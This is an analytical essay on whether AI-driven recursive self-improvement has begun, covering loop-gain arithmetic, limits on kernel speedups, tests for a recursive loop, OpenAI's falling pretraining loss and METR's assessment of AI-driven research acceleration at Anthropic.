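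The effect of the extra labor depends on how much research relies on labor. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this with a rule from economics. If a company splits its budget so that an extra dollar would add the same amount of research whichever input it bought, then 1% more of an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of the budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. By this rule, 1.8% more labor raises research effort by about 0.6%.

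Saved labor may add even less. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models progress as depending only on the computing available for experiments, so saved labor would add nothing. Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, rejects the strongest version of this view in *Updates from METR report* (2026) because AI labor has already made research about twice as fast without running into a shortage of computing. Davidson still considers it plausible that computing becomes the bottleneck later.

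The two channels also compete for chips, because the AI agents that save engineers' time run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 report that coding agents' share of the company's research computing had grown 100-fold in six months.

### How long one round takes

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "generation time" for the time one cycle of a feedback loop takes. Generation time differs greatly between the kinds of improvement.

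| Improvement | What goes in | What comes back | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster kernel | An evaluator and thousands of short timings | Computing in every run that uses the kernel, and engineers' time | Days |
| Better training method | Many small training runs, then tests on larger models | The same model for less computing, or a better model | Weeks of searching, then months of training |
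| Better chip design | Design work, checks and manufacturing | More computing per chip or per watt | Years |

A new kernel can start to free up computing power within days. A loop that depends on a better Gemini is slower, because each round includes training a new model. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that frontier training runs can take three months or more. A 1% saving shortens a 90-day run by about 22 hours, so it hardly speeds up the loop. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

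Some mathematical models of self-improvement predict infinite progress within a finite time. Ord shows that this can happen only if the rounds of improvement keep getting shorter, with no minimum length. Suppose AI researchers do all the work of making chips faster, and each doubling of chip speed halves the time they need for the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if every round takes at least a day, progress can still accelerate without ever becoming infinite. Some minimum is very likely, because training runs and building chip factories take time.

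### Loop gain

Loop gain, written *k*, is the proportional gain in the next round caused by each unit of proportional gain in this one. If a 1% saving leads to another saving of 0.5%, *k* is 0.5. After a first gain *g*, the second gain is *kg*, the third is *k*²*g*, and so on:

total = *g* + *kg* + *k*²*g* + *k*³*g* + …

Multiplying every term by *k* gives the same series without its first term, so *k* × total = total − *g*. Rearranging gives

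total = *g*/(1 − *k*)

The formula works only if *k* is below 1. It also adds percentages that should strictly be multiplied, which makes little difference for small gains. The table shows what happens after a first gain of 1%.

| Loop gain *k* | Second gain | Third gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1.11% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 0.81% | 10% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | no limit; 10% after ten gains |
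| 1.2 | 1.2% | 1.44% | no limit; about 26% after ten gains |

With a loop gain of 0.5, feedback doubles the original saving, and nearly all of the benefit arrives within five rounds. With a loop gain of 0.9, feedback multiplies the saving by ten, but most of the benefit takes about 22 rounds to arrive, or five and a half years if each round takes three months.

At a loop gain of 1, each efficiency gain leads to another of the same size. Above 1, each gain is larger than the one before, even if the developer adds no people or chips.

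*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* derives a similar threshold from what it calls a recursive reproduction number, which resembles the number of people each infected person infects in an epidemic. The number is the feedback that survives the development process divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. In this model, the length of a round doesn't affect whether the loop is above or below the threshold of 1, but it limits how fast the gains can grow. At a loop gain of 1.2, the size of the gains would double in about a year with three-month rounds, but grow by only about 6% per year with three-year rounds.

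A loop can also run through several companies. Suppose a 1% gain at either of two companies leads to a further 0.6% gain at that company and, through published code, shared tools or staff who change jobs, a 0.5% gain at the other. Each company's own loop gain is 0.6, but the pair's is 1.1. Companies do learn from one another. For example, two Chinese companies trained very large models with Muon, an optimizer that came from a public contest. A company that measured only its own loop could miss a stronger one across the industry.

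### What determines the loop gain

For either channel, the loop gain is roughly the product of three factors:

*k* = share of the saving spent on research × response of research effort × returns to research effort

The response is the percentage by which total research effort rises when computing or labor increases by 1%. The returns are the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort increases by 1%.

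Companies decide the first factor. Google can use freed chips to run experiments or to serve customers. If it uses them to serve customers, the saving helps research only through whatever extra revenue Google spends on research. Meta's faster ads models also help AI research mainly through revenue.

Economists who study research call the third factor the returns parameter, *r*. It combines two effects. Researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number may not double the pace of discovery, and new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In a period of steady progress, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put both growth rates at roughly threefold a year, so their *r* is 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but the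 uncertainty intervals range from 0.38 to 3.2.

These estimates matter most if AI does all the research. A 1% gain in the efficiency of running AI systems would then let the same chips run 1% more AI researchers. If the developer used them all for research and nothing else held them back, the first two factors would both be 1, and *k* would equal *r*. This is why people who study a possible "intelligence explosion", a dramatic acceleration of AI progress driven by AI, ask whether *r* is above 1. For efficiency gains alone, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates the returns at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. This interval is too wide to tell whether such a loop would grow or fade.

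People still do much of the research, so the loop gain is lower. Suppose a company spends half of the computing it saves on research, computing accounts for two-thirds of its research budget, and *r* is 1. The loop gain is then ½ × ⅔ × 1, or about 0.33, and a 1% saving eventually grows to 1.5%.

Even 0.33 is probably too high. Past efficiency gains also reduced the compute needed for experiments, so estimates of *r* from past data already include some of this feedback. Experiments may also have to get larger as the training runs they inform get larger. If so, the limited data that Chan and colleagues cite suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion.

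The company could instead spend the saved computing on a better model, which would then do more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of this loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. They estimate that a 1% gain in training efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points. When *r* is 1, the loop gain reaches 1 if each additional point makes research about 15% more productive.

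One estimate of the actual loop gain uses Anthropic's models, whose scores rose by 16 points from early 2025 to Opus 4.8. Early in that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speedup, which works out to about 9% per point. That gives a loop gain of about 0.6, enough to turn a 1% saving into about 2.4%.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speedup is very likely an overestimate, which would make the average loop gain less than 0.6. But they also think each point now adds more to research than it used to, so the current loop gain may be above the average.

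### What 1% is worth in days of progress

The computing needed to reach a given level of performance keeps falling as researchers find better methods. If it halves every *H* days, then a 1% saving is worth

*H* × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.0145 × *H* days of progress

Chan and colleagues use an estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that the computing needed to train a model to a given capability halves every 4.5 months. At this rate, Gemini's 1% saving equals two days of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checks its estimates by looking for models that match earlier ones with less training computing.

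Other estimates vary a lot. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate of a threefold reduction per year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold for the whole training process. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times per year.

| Yearly reduction in computing needed | Halving time | Value of a 1% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 3.3 days |
| 6.3 times | 4.5 months | 2.0 days |
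| 10 times | 3.6 months | 1.6 days |
| 60 times | 2.0 months | 0.9 days |

The faster the field moves, the fewer days of progress a 1% saving represents. A saving equal to two days of progress can still be worth millions of dollars, but a company relying on such savings alone would have to find a new one every two days to keep pace with the field.

### Why kernel gains have a ceiling

Faster code can't keep up that pace for long, because a chip can't exceed its peak speed. If a training run does the same arithmetic on the same chips, then

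largest possible speedup = 1/utilization

Raising utilization can make a training run at most 2.5 times faster if the run starts at 40%. The limit is 2 times for a run at 50%, about the level of the mid-sized Neurograf models in 2026, and 4.8 times for the Beam run, which reached 21%. The real limits are lower because chips have to spend some time exchanging data.

Even the full 2.5-fold speedup would equal only about six months of the field's progress at a halving time of 4.5 months, or ten months at the threefold yearly rate. A developer can get that benefit only once. New chips leave more room for tuning, but part of that work only restores the utilization engineers had reached on the old ones. Developers can also raise the peak speed itself by using number formats with fewer bits, which many chips process faster, but this changes the arithmetic and can affect what the model learns.

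The loop gain therefore falls as kernels improve. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible "growth spurt", in which AI speeds up one part of training until that part approaches its limit or the other parts take up most of the cost. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* similarly finds that, for research in general, a loop gain can be above 1 for a time, then drop below it as an approach runs out of easy improvements, and stay there until a new approach makes more improvements possible.

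Improvements to how a model learns have no known ceiling comparable to the 2.5-fold limit for kernels. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested where such gains come from. They paired publicly known model designs and training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each of those years, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest source of progress in this test was therefore data, which kernel searches don't improve.

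Large gains are still possible. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports a training method more than ten times as efficient as those of the leading open-weight models. Magic, a small AI developer, matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the computing. A better kernel could not provide a tenfold gain for a run already at 40% utilization.

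Learning methods have limits too, since no model can learn without any computing, but nobody knows where those limits are. Gains from better methods may also depend on growing amounts of computing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes could account for most of the progress from 2017 to 2023: the switch from an older type of network to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs. If developers stopped adding chips, methods like these would bring smaller gains, and the loop would be weaker than past progress suggests.

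Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times as large. In a comparison at the larger size, the whole fourfold gain would be attributed to the design, although most of it depends on the extra computing. Davidson agrees that this dependence weakens the loop, but expects the effect to be small if companies measure their progress every few months, as Davidson guesses they do, because computing grows too little in that time to distort the comparison much. The companies could settle the question by publishing those measurements.

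### Gains that add up and gains that compound

People often argue that 1% savings matter because many of them add up. A hundred independent 1% savings would cut a training run to 37% of its original length, making it 2.7 times as fast. If they all came from faster code, a run that started at 40% utilization would reach the 100% limit after 91 of them.

Efficiency gains can accumulate, with their savings multiplying together, even if none of them helps anyone find the next. They compound only if each gain also makes later ones arrive faster.

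Suppose a company finds one 1% saving per month for five years. Its training runs become 45% shorter, but it finds savings no faster at the end than at the beginning. If each saving also shortens the search for the next one by 1%, the company finds the same 60 savings in 45 months instead of 60. If each saving shortens the next search by only 0.1%, the company needs 58 months, a difference that would be hard to notice.

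Both of the faster cases assume that savings don't get harder to find. If each search would otherwise take 1% longer than the last, a 1% speedup from feedback cancels that out, and the company still finds one saving per month. If feedback provides only a 0.1% speedup, each search takes longer than the last, even though every saving helps a little with the next. Searches get faster only if the speedup from feedback outpaces the rising difficulty.

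A steady series of 1% savings produces an exponential curve, like compound interest, even if people do all the work and each saving is unrelated to the last. An exponential curve is therefore not enough to show that one gain helped produce the next. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), makes the related point that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement.

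Chan and colleagues calculate how efficiency gains would compound if AI did all the research and nothing else limited progress. With *r* at about 1.4, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the third 2.6. Within about a year and a half, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. If gains only accumulated, without helping to produce later ones, each doubling would keep taking 4.5 months.

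Real data are harder to interpret, because developers keep adding people and chips and their results arrive unevenly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the loss of 13 of the company's models on text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

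A loop could produce such an acceleration, but so could a backlog of ordinary research. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up its pretraining for two years, and that once it had solved those problems, it could apply two years of research at once and move on to larger runs. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but considers it the default explanation. It fits the timing of the change and doesn't require feedback from AI.

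Fast progress alone doesn't show that there is a recursive loop, because more people and chips can make progress fast even when the loop gain is below 1. A loop gain just above 1 may also take many rounds to become visible. To detect a loop, researchers need to measure over several rounds how much each efficiency gain added to research and how much harder the next one was to find.

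## Whether recursive self-improvement has begun

AI companies have published very few measurements of a loop over several rounds. The debate over whether recursive self-improvement has begun therefore relies on individual cases, such as Gemini's kernel, and on signs that AI progress as a whole has sped up.

### Four tests for a recursive loop

An improvement that an AI system finds is part of a recursive loop only if it passes four tests:

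- Contribution: the AI system did a material part of the work, so people would not have made the same improvement just as soon without it.
- Re-entry: developers put the improvement into the system that found it, or into that system's successor.
- Better improver: because of the improvement, the successor finds larger improvements or finds them sooner.
- Persistence: the effect continues over several rounds and doesn't fade after the first.

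A loop could pass all four of these tests even if engineers chose every problem, as long as the AI system's own output kept making the next search better.

| Case | Contribution | Re-entry | Better improver | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's job scheduling | Yes, the function runs across the fleet | Partly, because AI work shares the fleet with many other services | No evidence | No evidence |
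| Gemini's kernel | Yes, it beat the experts' tiling rule | Yes, it shortened Gemini's training | No evidence | No evidence, with one published saving |
| Meta's kernels | Yes, with large gains on whole ads models | Mostly no, though search records help train smaller kernel-writing models | Meta expects it but has published no measurement | No evidence |
| TPU circuits | Doubtful in 2025, because synthesis tools caught the same saving; more likely in 2026 | Yes, once the new TPUs train or run Gemini | No evidence | No evidence, and a round takes years |
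| Agents that rewrite training programs | Yes, on small models | Rarely, because most of the programs train only test models | No evidence | No evidence |

The kernel used to train Gemini comes closest to recursive self-improvement, because Gemini models found it. But training with the faster kernel still produces the same Gemini, which is no better at proposing code. If Google used the saved compute for experiments, any benefit to AlphaEvolve came through the researchers who ran them.

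AlphaEvolve finds better solutions with newer Gemini models. In the compiler experiments, Gemini 3 Pro improved on the best heuristic that Gemini 2.5 Pro had found, but a 1% saving in training time can explain almost none of the difference between the two models. To isolate the effect of one improvement, Google would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with it and one without, and run the same searches with both. Researchers can afford to do this with small models, but not with Gemini.

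There is a more direct case that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol feeds its improvements back into itself, because it rewrote the kernels it runs on. Each attempt at the next kernel then takes less compute, which makes Sol slightly better at making further improvements even though its abilities haven't changed. OpenAI has not reported how much a second round of rewriting saved.

### The argument that this is routine tooling

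People made many of the decisions behind these gains. Google's engineers had to choose the kernel, collect the matrix shapes and write the timing test before AlphaEvolve could do useful work. Claude agents ran the weak-supervision project almost entirely by themselves, but Anthropic notes that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. If a company needs an expert to find each new target, the number of experts limits how many improvements it can make.

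Other tools might have found the same gains. An autotuner could probably have matched the new tile sizes for Gemini's kernel, though less conveniently. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, a standard method for tuning numbers usually did as well as the rest of the search. When a cheaper tool would have found the same improvement, the AI system only saved time.

Computer engineers have also for decades used their existing products to build the next ones. Chip designers lay out new processors with software that runs on older processors, and programmers write compilers in the languages those compilers translate. GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, normally builds itself in three stages. An existing compiler translates GCC's source code, the resulting compiler translates the same code again, and the compiler from that second stage translates it a third time.

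The second version of GCC can run faster than the first because GCC's own optimizations went into it. But the third version should be identical to the second, so engineers compare the two to check for errors. Running faster doesn't help a compiler find better optimizations, so the loop ends after one round, and GCC isn't an example of recursive self-improvement even though it passes the tests for contribution and re-entry. On the published evidence, the same could be true of Gemini's kernel.

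The main reply is that a compiler gains a new optimization only when somebody writes one, whereas a general model brings new abilities to every task at once. Language models are now used to search for improvements in scheduling, caches, compilers, kernels, circuits and training programs. When Google trains a better Gemini, it can use that model in all these searches without redesigning them. Newer models have also done better in repeated tests of this work, including Anthropic's test on training code and Prime Intellect's experiments on the nanoGPT speedrun.

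Models are also beginning to make some of the decisions that people used to make. Anthropic examined 129 moments in early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem took the session in the wrong direction. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's choice or the researcher's was better.

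Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The sample favors the models because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. The models won only about 20% of the time on a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore better evidence that the models improved than that they can replace researchers.

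This reply makes a good case that models are getting better at making improvements, but it doesn't show that earlier models' discoveries are the reason. The loop is recursive only if AI's own work accounts for a substantial part of the progress from one generation to the next. If people's ideas, more data and more chips explain nearly all of that progress, AI is an improving tool but not part of a recursive loop. Individual kernels can't show which is the case, because each is a tiny part of what goes into a model.

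### What AI developers mean by the term

In the white paper introducing AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind described the gains for AI development as moderate and said the feedback loop for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve took months. It claimed that AlphaEvolve was feeding back into AI research, but not that this feedback was already accelerating.

When Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet" in June 2026, it meant only that AI had not met the company's much more demanding definition of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic described three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, efficiency gains compound while people still set the direction of research and judge the results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic thinks its evidence points toward the second, and it reserves the term "full recursive self-improvement" for the third.

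Compounding gains could count as recursive under the four tests even if people set the direction. Anthropic could therefore hold, without contradiction, both that recursive self-improvement has not arrived and that AI is helping to produce a series of further improvements.

In November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind credited recursive self-improvement for Gemini's gains, but reportedly said its full form was distant. He uses the term for a process that people still direct, much as OpenAI does when it says it sees "early signs". His position is compatible with Anthropic's, although they sound opposed, because both companies describe AI as already contributing to its own development and neither describes a system that does all the work.

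Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold that depends less on terminology, for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, and not from more computing or other inputs. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

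Meeting that threshold would show that AI contributes a lot to research, but not that research keeps accelerating, because AI could double the pace once and then keep it there. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. This wording treats the full form as something still to be prevented.

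Some disagreements would remain even if everybody used the same definition. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

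Nearly all the cases in the table involve searches that depend on an automatic evaluator. If AI remains weaker at work that can't be checked automatically, it could become extremely good at speeding up a given program while people are still needed to decide which research to pursue. Anthropic agrees that Claude's judgment about goals still has large gaps, but suggests that models may acquire this judgment in time, as they have other abilities they once lacked. It also argues that most progress in AI comes from routine experiments, which Claude can already run.

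Cotra expects much faster change. Cotra writes that if the recent acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues about how far research can go without human judgment and how soon other limits will appear.

### An agent that rewrites another agent

Small experiments can directly test whether a system has become better at making improvements, because researchers can change one part of the system and keep the rest fixed. In AIDE², a July 2026 project by the company Weco, one AI agent spent eight days rewriting another. This is closer to recursion than tuning a kernel, because the system being improved is itself an agent.

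A rewritten agent that scores higher on its usual tasks has not necessarily become better at improving agents. Researchers can test this by giving the original and rewritten versions the same starting agent to improve, with the same time and computing budget. If the rewritten version produces a better agent, the first round of rewriting has helped with the second. Repeating the test over further rounds would show whether the benefit grows, stays constant or fades.

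This comparison also has to use new tasks. An agent can improve on familiar tasks by learning their quirks, just as AlphaEvolve-like systems can overfit to public tests, and such gains wouldn't help it rewrite other agents. Rewriting an agent's program also doesn't by itself change the language model inside it. The new program can use the model more effectively, but the model's abilities limit the gains until somebody trains a better model.

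### What OpenAI's falling loss measures

OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling faster, which is one of the few public signs of faster progress in whole models. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate the loss, which OpenAI reports as log-perplexity. For each token in a test text, the calculation takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The loss is the average of these numbers, so lower is better.

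*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's figures for average log loss per token, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. As a geometric average, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40%, and the later model about 47%.

Cotra and Denain calculated the sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines, which meet in February 2026, to the losses plotted against release date. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit.

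The ratio of seven partly reflects how little happened before 2026. At the earlier rate of 0.022 per year, the loss would fall by only about 0.07 in a little over three years, less than the 0.08 drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The long first line therefore averages an early drop with a plateau, and almost any return to normal progress after a plateau would look like a sharp acceleration.

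GPT-4.5, a larger model released in early 2025, was an exception to the plateau. Mowshowitz notes that it scored about the same as GPT-5.5. OpenAI could therefore reach that loss with a big enough model a year before the break. Part of the 2026 drop in loss brought OpenAI's main models down to a level it had reached earlier at greater expense. Reaching it more cheaply is progress, but it is less surprising than a series of new lows.

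Measurement problems could also distort the curve. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, to one that tends to use fewer, longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the average loss per token can rise even if the model predicts the text equally well. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, GPT-4o would look worse than it was and the plateau would look flatter. The change can't explain the fall in 2026 among models that share a tokenizer.

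The set of test text is also small, as OpenAI admits. The philosopher Toby Ord has warned that the curve's shape may be a measurement artifact, which Mowshowitz considers possible but doubtful.

### How much of the fall came from AI

OpenAI's chart doesn't show how much computing went into training each model, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis. Without that information, readers can't separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. A model trained with ten times the computing should have a lower loss even if researchers had learned nothing new. Release dates add uncertainty too, because a company can hold a finished model for months or release several in quick succession.

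gw's proposed explanation, a backlog of ordinary research, has support from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described the model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the break. gw guesses that the next big step came five or six months later, which leaves enough time for a large training run of three or four months. Solving old pretraining problems would also have let OpenAI use chips it could not use effectively before.

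Better training data could account for more of the fall. In small-scale experiments by Patel and Han, better data improved efficiency far more than better models did. Raschka mentions the choice of how much code to include as one of the unglamorous sources of progress in pretraining. OpenAI measures its loss on code from its own codebase, so training on more or better code would lower this loss in particular. A lower loss on code can therefore overstate how much the model improved at everything else.

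But AI can also improve training data. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who observed that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by experiment. For example, an agent can train small models on different selections of text and keep the best selection. AI could therefore have contributed to the fall by improving data, without inventing a new architecture or optimizer, but OpenAI has not published how much AI contributed.

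OpenAI reports growing help from its agents. *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March 2026 and 46% in October. OpenAI's coding agent Codex also took part in research that led to insights about pretraining.

AI was probably not the main cause of the first part of the fall. If a model came out in March 2026 after three or four months of training, its developers must have settled most of the design by late 2025. They could have used only the agents available then, and even the agents of March 2026 failed on more than three-quarters of the longer tasks. AI may have contributed much more to the later models, which OpenAI developed while its agents were rapidly improving.

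Pachocki places the largest effect in the future, writing that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one AI has already brought in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If such an avalanche had been the main cause of the fall in 2026, there would be less reason to forecast one for 2027.

The pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful for research. Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning.

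In 2026, the text-prediction loss of OpenAI's models broke from its earlier trend, but two measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR researchers. In a note of December 5, they hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model could predict text better without gaining as much from long reasoning.

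A loop depends on what the finished model can do, so this mismatch weakens the loss data as evidence. If better pretraining had already made OpenAI's models much better at research, some measure of capability should eventually accelerate too, though scores can lag and existing benchmarks may miss abilities that matter for AI research. Still, the loss curve alone isn't enough to determine whether the models have become better at improving AI.

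### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's case is different because METR looked directly for AI's contribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal evidence that outsiders normally can't see. Its main estimate, as summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

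METR concluded that AI probably caused most of this acceleration. According to Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, METR thinks the pace may have risen at first for a mixture of reasons, but AI is probably the main reason it has stayed high. Anthropic kept secret the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both it and Anthropic remain very uncertain about how to combine it.

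If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled the researchers' output. AI progress comes partly from more computing power for training and partly from better methods. If each used to supply half and computing power kept growing at its old rate, progress on methods would have to triple for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

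Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labor when computing power is fixed, so doubling output takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times. New methods also get harder to find, so Cotra estimates that the current effect would have to be about tenfold. Anthropic's employees informally report an effect of about twelvefold.

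The agreement between these two figures is weaker evidence than it appears. Cotra assumes that AI caused the doubling and works out what would have to be true. The employees' figure comes from their own impressions, and Anthropic expected even their earlier fourfold estimate to be somewhat too high.

Extra computing may explain a large part of the acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of it to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for less than 50%. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more computing for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which research progress is proportional to

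labor^0.55 × computing^0.45

If labor and computing both double, research progress doubles, and labor accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% would attribute about 44% to AI's labor.

If Anthropic bought the additional computing because of AI, one could still count AI as an indirect cause of the acceleration. But a company can't keep increasing its spending at any rate it likes. The part of the acceleration that depends on buying chips would end when spending stopped growing faster, while gains that fed back through better models could continue. It therefore makes sense to count the two separately when deciding whether a loop can sustain itself.

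A change in training methods could also have produced much of the doubling. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, discusses METR's assessment and compares Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Anthropic's scores did not speed up like this until late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once, by a similar factor, so Anthropic may simply have made the same transition later.

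Epoch AI found that the earlier acceleration coincided with several related changes, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power used when models answer. One of its four measures, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. The benchmark allows models only five attempts at writing working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has focused less on such conditions. This fits the view that new training methods, rather than a general speedup of research, caused the earlier acceleration.

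After a jump in capabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. It could not publish the details. The research was done with older models, so this conclusion doesn't conflict with METR's view that AI became the main reason for the fast pace of progress later in 2026.

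The shape of the curve doesn't show which of these explanations is right either. nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's progress as roughly linear after the break, which is what a one-time change in methods would produce. A strong loop might be expected to bend the line upward, but a growing contribution from AI could also produce a straight line if rising difficulty cancels it out. Cotra points out that new methods get harder to find more quickly when progress is faster, so AI's help would have to keep growing just to hold the new pace.

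Davidson separates the loop into three stages: more capable models supply more research labor, more labor increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. METR's findings are strongest on the first stage. As the models' scores rose by about two years' worth of progress at the old rate, research labor at Anthropic appears to have grown a great deal, much more than Davidson had expected.

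The evidence is weaker that extra labor can keep raising research effort without faster growth in computing. The doubling is evidence against the view that labor barely matters, but it doesn't rule out a limit at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic removed its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

Davidson takes the faster progress as a sign that research effort pays off slightly better than expected. If AI supplied less of the extra labor than METR thinks, something else must explain the acceleration, such as higher returns to research or, as Tadepalli suggests, larger experiment budgets. Of these two, only higher returns would make a future loop stronger. Davidson considers the findings evidence that progress will accelerate once AI does all the research, but writes that it "could still go either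 way".
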